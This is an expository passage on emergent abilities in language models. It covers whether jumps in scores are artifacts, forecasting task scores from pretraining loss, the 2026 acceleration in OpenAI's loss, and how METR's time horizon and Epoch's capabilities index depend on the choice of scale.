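Much of this evidence concerns jumps during training, whereas the 2022 definition compares finished models of different sizes. A jump during training need not mean a jump across model sizes, but it can cause one. Suppose three models of increasing size would learn to copy a string after 200,000, 100,000 and 50,000 steps. If training stops at 143,000 steps, as it does for Pythia, only the two larger models learn to do it. A plot of the finished models would show a jump between the smallest model and the next, even though the number of steps needed only halves from each model to the next.

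A benchmark's overall score would still jump only if its questions became solvable at about the same time, and the Pythia experiments suggest that they often don't. Even among prompts for the same copying task, the jump came at different training steps, so the researchers studied prompts one at a time. An average over many prompts would have risen more gradually. Random variation between seeds similarly smooths an average over many runs.

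Direct evidence of a jump over model size in a continuous metric is scarcer. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Gu and colleagues mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large collection of web pages. When biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, a model memorized almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Memorization also had a threshold in model size, and both transitions appeared in the loss on held-out text as well as in the scores. This is close to the evidence that critics of Schaeffer and colleagues needed, although the task was to memorize facts and the researchers built the mixture themselves.

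The same survey also reports evidence against jumps. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed the scores of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and of 4,569 models on six harder ones, all from a public leaderboard. They found no sharp transition on any of the 12. Scores changed gradually with size, sometimes in waves, and on a few of the harder benchmarks they declined among the largest models. But the leaderboard combines models with different designs and training data, and the size at which an ability appears differs between families, as it did for GPT-3 and LaMDA. Pooling thousands of such models would make many separate jumps look like a gradual rise. The result strongly suggests that no single size threshold applies across models, but it is weak evidence about how scores change within one family.

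The experiments that did find jumps are also limited mainly by the small size of their models. The Pythia models tested had at most 410 million parameters, and the hidden breakthroughs appeared in models with 9 and 40 million. The largest model in the experiments with many seeds had 1.5 billion, and an appendix mentions only 20 seeds per mixture for it. The exam results extend to 32 billion parameters, but they show a bend rather than a jump. For models as large as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, no one has published a comparable set of seeds or checkpoints that would show whether the loss on addition jumped.

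### Gradual change beneath a jump

A defender of the artifact argument could also reply that even the loss may be too coarse a metric. A progress measure is a number, computed from a network's internals, that changes steadily while a mechanism forms. The best-known example, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, comes from networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Such a network soon memorizes its training problems, but its accuracy on new ones stays near chance for a long time before suddenly rising. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out the finished network's method, which relies on trigonometric identities. They then measured how much of that method was present at earlier checkpoints and found that it grew steadily the whole time accuracy on new problems was near chance. The weights in Barak's parity networks similarly changed early.

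Gradual changes in individual attention heads can also combine into a sudden one. In controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues (2024), many heads slowly developed the ability to continue repeated sequences. Their contributions largely added up, and only the total showed a sharp transition.

These findings explain some jumps without removing them. Ice on a stove absorbs heat steadily, so a graph of the heat absorbed shows no jump, but the ice still melts at 0°C. Similarly, a jump in loss is real even if a measure of the network's internals changes smoothly, because the model's predictions did change quickly. The smooth measure is evidence against the stronger claim that the network reorganized itself all at once.

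Changes inside a network can also be sudden. In the Pythia models, attention patterns changed between neighbouring checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites an experiment in which attention to grammatical structure formed suddenly, during a sharp drop in loss and before scores on a grammar test improved.

Researchers have even more freedom in choosing a progress measure than in choosing a metric for answers, because a network has millions of parameters and some combination of them will probably change smoothly before almost any jump. The measure for modular addition is convincing because Nanda and colleagues derived it from the method the network uses, but they could do that only after training had finished. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nearly all demonstrations of early internal change are retrospective in this way.

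## Can a smooth metric predict when a task score will rise?

A smooth metric can help people decide whether to train the next model only if it can forecast where a task score will start to rise. With that forecast, they could anticipate even a steep rise. If the metric only explains after training why the rise looks sharp, the emergent ability remains unpredictable.

In a 2023 blog post, Wei raised the open question of whether anyone could use the loss and accuracy of several small models on a task to predict a large model's loss, and then convert that loss into an exact-match score. He thought a smooth loss curve made an eventual rise in the score likely, but wanted to know how accurately anyone could predict when it would come. He wrote that GPT-4's loss on certain evaluations was predictable from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, while other behaviours were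 unpredictable even from models trained with half as much. OpenAI had also forecast some of GPT-4's task scores, but it didn't disclose how, and it acknowledged that some abilities remained unpredictable, as Berti and colleagues note.

### From scale to loss, and from loss to score

Many later forecasts use the method Wei described. The forecaster fits one curve to predict loss from training compute, and another to predict the task score from loss. Suppose three models have answered questions with four-token answers.

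| Relative compute | Loss per token on the answers | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 1,000 (forecast) | 0.2 | 45% |

The loss halves with each tenfold increase in compute, so the forecast for the next model is 0.2. In the first three rows, the negative logarithm of the score is four times the loss, so a loss of 0.2 should give a score of $e^{-0.8}$, or 45%.

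Errors in the loss forecast carry over to the score. If the loss turned out to be 0.25, the score would be 37%. The model size at which a score starts to rise is even harder to forecast when loss falls slowly as models grow. With the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for text in general, a 10% error in the loss makes the forecast size wrong by a factor of 3.5.

A more basic problem is that researchers can't fit the second curve without models that already score above chance. In the exam experiments with models of up to 32 billion parameters, every model stayed near chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. A researcher whose best model had a loss of 2.3 could have correctly predicted that the next one would reach 2.0, but would have had no basis for predicting its exam score.

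The second curve can also shift. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of what small models can show about large ones, describes a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. They found that pretraining loss corresponds to ability across changes in model size, design and vocabulary, as long as the training data stay the same. Developers usually change their data between generations of models, so a curve fitted to one generation may not apply to the next.

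### How wrong options spoil a forecast

On multiple-choice tests, even a perfect forecast of the loss on the correct option can give the wrong score. In their 2024 paper on why forecasting had remained so difficult, Schaeffer and colleagues traced where the difficulty enters, using 12 benchmarks and five families of open models. Accuracy comes out of a chain of calculations:

$$\log p(\text{correct}) \;\rightarrow\; p(\text{correct}) \;\rightarrow\; \frac{p(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)} \;\rightarrow\; \text{right or wrong}$$

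The first two quantities measure the correct option against everything the model could write. The third is the correct option's share of the total probability the model gives to the listed options. The answer counts as right if no other option has a larger share.

For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely each quantity followed training compute within a model family. On ARC Challenge, for example, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions with log-probability, but for only 40% with the correct option's share. The Brier score did no better than the share, and accuracy did worse.

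Part of the last drop would occur even if every question switched from wrong to right once as model rank rose, and never switched back. If only the top tenth of models answer such a question correctly, the correlation between correct answers and model rank is just 0.52. It exceeds 0.75 only if the switch occurs within the middle half of the models. But this can't explain the fall from 90% to 40%, because the share is still a continuous quantity.

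To see what goes wrong, suppose a question has three options, and three models of increasing size give the correct one probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. The loss falls by 0.69 from each model to the next, and a forecaster correctly predicts that the next model will give the correct option a probability of 0.40. The table shows three ways that model could divide the remaining 0.60 between the two wrong options and text that isn't one of the options.

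| Correct option | Wrong option A | Wrong option B | Correct option's share | Brier score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0 |

The loss on the correct option is the same in every row, but the model gets the question wrong in the last one. Even an accurate forecast of the correct option's share might not be enough to predict whether the model gets the question right. With three options, a share above one half guarantees a right answer and a share below one third guarantees a wrong one, but a share in between could result in either.

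The Brier score varies just as much as the share because it also depends on the wrong options. Three of the researchers behind the 2024 results had used it in 2023 to show that LaMDA's jumps disappeared under a continuous metric. The 2024 results show that a metric can change smoothly and still be hard to forecast.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. These probabilities are loosely linked to the probability of the correct option, which gives forecasters some basis for a prediction, but the paper leaves open whether the forecasts would be accurate enough. Wrong options are mainly a problem for forecasting scores on multiple-choice tests, since questions that ask for a written answer don't list any.

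### Counting rare successes

Hu and colleagues measure the success rate directly where they can, instead of converting from loss. Repeated attempts give small models scores above zero, which the researchers can extrapolate. They trained two series of models, one on computer code and one on a mixture of code and other text. They used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the scores of a model with 2.4 billion.

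They made each forecast twice, once by fitting a single curve to the average success rate and once by fitting a curve to each question and averaging the forecasts. They fitted questions separately because easy ones approach a 100% success rate while hard ones are still near zero. The small models had too few successes on some hard questions, so for those the researchers applied Wei's proposal to one question at a time. They forecast the loss on the correct answer and converted it into a success rate, using the relationship they had seen on easier questions.

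| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing short programs), code-only series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The abstract highlights the best result, an error of 0.05% of the actual score on HumanEval. On Emoji Movie, the task here that researchers usually cite as emergent, the same method was off by 19% and the simpler one by 9%. Both are still good forecasts of scores so small that a conventional test would show zero. But the 2.4-billion-parameter model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used for the forecast, and it still failed more than 99% of the time on Emoji Movie. The experiment therefore shows that slow progress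 before a rise can be predictable, but not that anyone could have forecast the rise itself.

Another experiment in the same paper gives reason for doubt. Hu and colleagues tested their models on eight BIG-Bench tasks that require learning an unusual pattern from a few examples in the prompt. If loss followed a single power law, plotting $\ln(-\ln(\text{score}))$ against the logarithm of model size would give a straight line. On five of the tasks, the line bent downwards, so scores improved faster and faster as models grew. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts per question, which left too few points to judge the shape. Each curve is fairly uncertain because each task had only 20 questions, but all five bent the same way.

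Hu and colleagues call this pattern accelerated emergence and prove that a chain of reasoning steps can't produce it. If each step's success rate follows its own power law, the line for the whole chain is either straight or bends the other way. The easy steps improve quickly at first, and later the hardest step limits the score.

Their alternative is that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task and succeeds if at least one of them works. Suppose there are two mechanisms, which succeed with probabilities $\exp(-5N^{-0.1})$ and $\exp(-50N^{-0.6})$, where $N$ is the model's size relative to the smallest model.

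| Relative size | Slowly improving mechanism | Quickly improving mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| 100 | 4% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 14% | 82% |

Anyone who tested only models up to relative size 100 would see just the slowly improving mechanism, and would forecast 14% for the largest model instead of 82%. Measuring the small models better wouldn't help much, because the second mechanism contributes almost nothing to their scores.

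The evidence for this explanation is limited. A curve that assumes two mechanisms fitted the scores better than a straight line, but it has twice as many adjustable parameters, and Hu and colleagues call their validation superficial. The acceleration itself is better supported, and GPT-3's performance on three-digit addition follows the same shape.

### Bringing the rise forward

When small models score at chance, another option is to finetune them (train them further on examples of the task). In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) ask whether current models that score at chance can be used to predict whether the next generation will do better. They found that with finetuning, scores start to rise in less capable models. They finetuned small models on different amounts of data, tracked how the starting point of the rise moved, and fitted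 a curve to predict where it would be without finetuning.

They tested this on four benchmarks where large open models already scored above chance, including MMLU and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. In some cases they accurately predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would pass the threshold. That is more than Wei thought possible in 2023 for some abilities. The range is still short, since four times the compute means only about twice the parameters if the training text grows in proportion. The gap between GPT-3's two largest models was far wider. The method also needs training examples for the task, so it can't be used to predict an ability that nobody has thought to test for.

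Berti and colleagues describe a related approach by Zhang and colleagues (2024), who use simpler tasks as proxies. If scores on an easy task correlate with later success on a hard one, small models' results on the easy task can help forecast that success. Zhang and colleagues found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, but still somewhat predictable. However, a correlation among past models may not hold for the next one.

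Wu and Lo found that while the overall score stays flat, scores on easy and hard questions move in opposite directions. To forecast the overall score, they therefore fit a separate curve to each group, using only models below the threshold, then extend the curves and combine them. This works only if the curves are heading in the right direction at the threshold. Scores on the easy questions begin their second rise only at about that point, so someone with data only from the decline before it might predict that scores will keep falling.

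Wu and Lo expect the second rise because they see a similar pattern in deep double descent, where a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. They also found the mixture of opposite trends on six datasets, ranging from arithmetic to questions about Hindu mythology. The comparison makes a recovery plausible but doesn't determine the model size at which it starts, which a forecaster most needs to know.

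### How often do forecasts work?

A method that works on a few chosen tasks may fail on most others. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on pretraining loss and task scores. In 39% of cases, the scores, after a suitable transformation, followed a straight line closely enough to support a forecast. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the trend.

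The 39% is the share of tasks whose scores follow a straight line across existing models. The share that can be forecast accurately could be higher, since some of the remaining tasks may follow another predictable curve, and Lourie and colleagues urge researchers to study those cases. It could also be lower, because a line that fits existing models well may not fit the next one. The result does show that a successful forecast on one benchmark shouldn't be treated as evidence that the method will work on another.

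Krajewski and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They fit task scores directly to the training budget, instead of predicting the loss first and then the score from the loss. When they kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed, a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks. They found that this direct fit extrapolated better than the two-step method, in which the errors from both steps add up.

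This is close to the relationship Schaeffer and colleagues derived for exact match in 2023, in which the negative logarithm of the score is a power of model size. It therefore has the same weakness when improvement speeds up, as happened with GPT-3 on addition. A direct fit can forecast how a rise will continue once scores have begun to move, but it has little information to use when every available model scores at chance.

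The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Krajewski and colleagues held the experimental set-up fixed, while Lourie and colleagues found that trends change when the set-up does. A developer who trains a planned series of models on the same data and tests them in the same way can expect better forecasts than an outsider comparing models from several companies. Even then, a single training run can miss the forecast by chance, since different random seeds can give very different scores on the same task.

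*Small-Scale Experiments* similarly calls the results across the field mixed, and concludes that well-chosen metrics can reduce the irregularity in task scores but can't eliminate it.

### The faster fall in loss in 2026

In November 2026, the gap between forecasting loss and forecasting abilities began to matter in practice for the leading laboratories. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress and published OpenAI's own record. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so log-perplexity is the same as loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability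 of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model.

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, then analysed the losses of 13 models on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and one year at the later rate.

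This trend is over time, not scale. A scaling law relates loss to parameters, training text or compute, while a trend over release dates also reflects better training methods and decisions about when to build a large model. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, some of the sudden speed comes from earlier progress that was released late, and the rate may not last. The user offers this as the default explanation, not as an established fact.

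Changes in measurement may also have affected the curve. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss per token depends on how a model divides text. If the total loss on a passage is 270, the loss per token is 0.90 when the passage has 300 tokens and 1.00 when it has 270, although the model predicts the passage equally well. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the way loss was measured produced the graph's shape. The blog's author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

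Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, which could lower their loss on code without improving them as much elsewhere. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) provides some evidence against this. Ivanov measured the loss of 19 models with public weights on code, web pages and other text, corrected for differences in vocabulary, and found that the three losses correlated strongly. But the models he tested come from other companies, and he isn't sure how far his findings apply to closed models like OpenAI's.

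Even if the acceleration is real, it concerns only pretraining, the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. Kaplan, who was first author on the 2020 scaling laws, writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises tasks such as coding and gets rewards for good results. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's graph also shows little change in loss from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A forecaster who relied on loss alone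 would have expected little progress in those years.

Ivanov used each model's loss before post-training and its release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of that improvement came without any reduction in loss. A curve fitted to older models to predict score from loss will therefore underestimate the scores of newer ones.

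A sudden change in loss also need not appear in measures of ability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers noted on 5 December that OpenAI's loss had broken from its earlier trend, while the capability measures ECI and MCI had not. They suggest that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at greater length. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual reports. The way an index or a time horizon (the length of task a model can complete) is scaled also affects whether it would show such a break.

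If a task becomes solvable at a known loss, and the training data and later training stay similar, the faster fall in loss means models should solve it sooner than the old trend implied. At the 2026 rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.70.

The loss doesn't show which abilities a model will gain. OpenAI matched loss levels to abilities after building the models. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. To meet Wei's challenge, a laboratory would have to name the tasks and its expected scores before training the model.

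## Which scale shows how fast models are improving?

In 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models broke from its earlier trend while two broader measures of capability did not. Whether progress appears to have sped up therefore depends on the metric, as it did with GPT-3's arithmetic. In *General capability – and capabilities generally – have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis (2026) compares two popular charts. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from about 50 benchmarks, has risen in a nearly straight line. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, has grown exponentially. Lewis argues that the charts show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes, and that neither really measures AI capability.

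### Order, differences and ratios

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who was faster but not by how much.

On an interval scale, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as a rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is just the freezing point of water. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so its values can be compared by multiples. For example, a race that took 20 seconds took twice as long as one that took 10.

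An ordinal scale is enough to say that one model is better than another. Saying that models improved twice as much this year as last year requires an interval scale, because it compares two differences. Saying that one model is twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale.

A benchmark score is a ratio scale for the number of correct answers, but not necessarily for the ability behind them. In Lewis's example, someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but it would be absurd to call the first person 50% better.

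### What a change of scale can alter

Let $y(x)$ be a score that depends on model size or release date $x$, and let $g$ be a continuous, strictly increasing function. Replacing $y$ with $g(y)$ changes the slope and the curvature of the graph. If both functions are smooth, the new curvature is

$$\frac{d^2}{dx^2}\,g(y(x)) = g'(y)\,y'' + g''(y)\,(y')^2$$

The second term can outweigh the first, so the same progress can curve upwards on one scale and downwards on another. Four models with scores of 10, 20, 40 and 80 seem to improve faster and faster. On a logarithmic scale, the steps between them are equal. On the scale $-1/y$, which keeps them in the same order, each step is half the one before.

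Any such rescaling keeps the models in the same order. It also keeps a flat stretch flat, because equal scores remain equal. If a score jumps from 5% to 80% without passing through the values between, $g$ can make that break look smaller but can't remove it. A continuous $g$ also can't create a break in a continuous curve.

A bend, where a line suddenly becomes steeper, is less reliable because it disappears if the rescaling $g$ has an opposite bend at the same score. Because a chart shows a limited number of models, any rising series of points can be rescaled to lie on a straight line.

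Under the simple $p^L$ model, exact match and the expected number of wrong tokens both depend only on $p$, so switching between them is a rescaling with the direction reversed. Many other changes of metric are not rescalings, because a metric such as the multiple-choice grade has the same value for many different probabilities. Averaging can also change the order of the models. Suppose one model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to the correct answers to two questions, and another assigns 0.9 and 0.2. The second has the higher average probability, but the first has the higher average log-probability.

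### From step accuracy to task length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show how the same improvement can look like a slowdown on one scale and exponential growth on another. As in the $p^L$ model, suppose that errors are independent and that one uncorrected error ruins the task. With $n$ steps and an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step, the chance of success is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Setting this equal to a required success rate $q$ and taking logarithms gives the longest task the model can complete at that rate:

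$$n = \frac{\ln q}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{-\ln q}{\varepsilon}$$

The approximation holds when errors are rare. With $q = 0.5$, an error rate of 1% gives about 69 steps, and 0.1% gives about 693.

| Accuracy per step | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps |

Gains in accuracy per step shrink from 9 percentage points to 0.9 and then to 0.09, while the length of task a model can complete grows about tenfold each time. Success on a task of fixed length, such as 50 steps, jumps and then levels off. If developers cut the error rate by the same factor every year, task length grows exponentially, even though accuracy per step seems to stall just below 100%.

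Real models don't fit the assumptions exactly. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step changes during a long task, and that models sometimes correct their mistakes. The formula also implies that the tasks a model completes 50% of the time are 3.1 times as long as those it completes 80% of the time, whatever its error rate. In METR's data, they are about 5 times as long, so success falls more gradually with length than the formula predicts.

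### METR's time horizon

Real tasks don't come divided into steps, so METR measures their length in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

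$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task and $\beta$ sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. It describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the test suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more grew from 14 to 31.

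GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task near the horizon, it would succeed in all six attempts at a task only 1.6% of the time. So length is only part of what makes a task hard for a model.

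Lewis uses horizons of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives matching figures of about 5 and 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's data file lists Opus 4.6 at about 12.0 hours. METR first reported about 14.5 hours, then corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because the model completed nearly all the tasks that could have shown its limits.

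METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. It added the warning in May 2026, along with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Metavert, reviewers also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

The growth rate is more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Doubling the human time for every task doubles every horizon but leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. If METR's strongest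 professionals tended to do the hardest tasks, those tasks would seem too short, and the results would understate the growth in horizons. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and asked METR for the data.

METR doesn't present the horizon as a measure of general capability. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and notes that its own tasks are cleaner than most real work. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

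### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Different benchmarks are hard for different models, so a simple average of their scores is difficult to interpret. Epoch AI, a research group, instead estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. Its formula comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to score tests:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

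$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply its scores separate stronger from weaker models. With $\alpha_b = 1$, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, so their capabilities are 3 units apart.

The ECI's zero point and the size of its unit are conventions. GPT-5 first had an ECI of 2.7 and now has 150, because Epoch changed how it sets the scale. Like a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, such a change doesn't affect the ratio of one difference to another. But that ratio does depend on the logistic curve $\sigma$, which is Lewis's main objection to using the index to measure rates of progress.

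On a benchmark with $\alpha_b = 1$, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit under the logistic curve, the same as a rise from 88% to 95%. If a straight line replaced the curve, the first rise would count for more than three times as much as the second. The two options fit benchmark data about equally well. In a comparison Lewis cites from the paper behind the index, a logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores, and a straight line cut off at both ends explained 86.8%. Lewis concedes that the choice would make little difference to the general shape of the chart over the whole range of models.

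Epoch accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the ECI. But according to Lewis, Epoch maintains that the index is linear in capability, or at least in how impressive models are, and that a change in its trend means progress has sped up or slowed down. An early version of the index put the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at about twice that between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people had found the later step less impressive. The researchers suggested that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made that step feel smaller, or that sparse data had made the older estimates unreliable. Lewis thinks the size of the gaps comes mostly from the assumptions of the statistical model behind the index.

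### Does the exponential describe the models?

Lewis plotted the share of METR's tasks that each model completed, without converting it to a time horizon. The share rose in a roughly straight line until about 2024 and in a steeper straight line afterwards. Each extra 6 percentage points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon, so a steady rise in the share appears as exponential growth in the horizon.

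The raw score isn't a more natural scale, though. It rises steadily because METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of human time, with roughly as many taking one to two hours as two to four. If the tasks had been spread evenly over hours, the raw score would have grown exponentially too, until it approached 100%.

Lewis grants that METR measured human times independently, so the exponential growth is a finding and not true by definition. But he suggests that the growth is exponential mostly because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder relative to their ability. On maintenance tasks from METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times faster than the outside professionals it hired. Few people would say the engineers were ten times as capable, and it is unclear which group's time is the true length of the task.

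He then asks what would follow if capability were proportional to the time horizon. The horizon was 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and grew by another 426 minutes with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. That one update would therefore be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the update is 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 doublings from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5.

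The example uses a very uncertain estimate for Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.5 fixed at 293 minutes, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 allows a gain from 25 minutes to 61 hours. At the 80% horizon, Lewis's comparison gives an advance only 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the argument doesn't depend on this pair of models, because whenever a quantity doubles repeatedly, each doubling adds as much as all the earlier ones put together.

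One reader on LessWrong proposed simply taking the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a straight line. Lewis replied that a logarithmic axis may make the graph clearer but doesn't show whether capability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm. Another reader noted that the ECI and time horizons have a correlation of 0.85, which suggests that they measure something in common. Lewis agreed, but a high correlation is weak evidence about the size of intervals. When he replaced each model's ECI with its rank, which discards all information about intervals, the ranks still correlated at about 0.97 with the original index.

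The best case for taking the horizon at face value is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long may be worth about twice as much. Lewis considers this reasonable but poorly supported so far. Horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, but over the same period METR's studies of software engineers found effects on productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain.

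### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* says horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. According to Metavert, METR currently estimates that horizons for models since 2023 double every 129 days, or grow about sevenfold a year, with a confidence interval of fivefold to elevenfold. Growth in the ECI also sped up in 2024, so the two measures seem to support each other.

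Lewis suggests that they may share a distortion instead. The easiest quarter of METR's suite consists mostly of very short tasks, each a single small action in software work. Most of the other tasks come from a separate collection of longer ones. If a longer task is a chain of small actions, a slight gain in accuracy per action produces a larger gain in success, as in the $p^L$ model. Models that improved at a steady rate would therefore gain slowly on the short tasks and faster on the long ones. The raw score started to rise faster at about 25%, where the suite switches from one collection to the other.

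The ECI went through a similar change. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mainly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers began to release models trained to reason. Lewis calculated that these benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older benchmarks. Epoch's formula has a parameter for this sharpness, called discrimination, which should correct for the difference, but the correction depends on the logistic curve having the right shape for every benchmark.

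Lewis also reports that, strangely, Opus 4.6's time horizon falls by about 25% if you change all its failures on short tasks in METR's data to successes. The edit makes the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% success at a shorter task length. A single logistic curve therefore doesn't describe both short and long tasks well.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar unevenness by a different method. He reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere this relationship was close to linear. A horizon could therefore grow from 3 to 30 minutes with much less improvement than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

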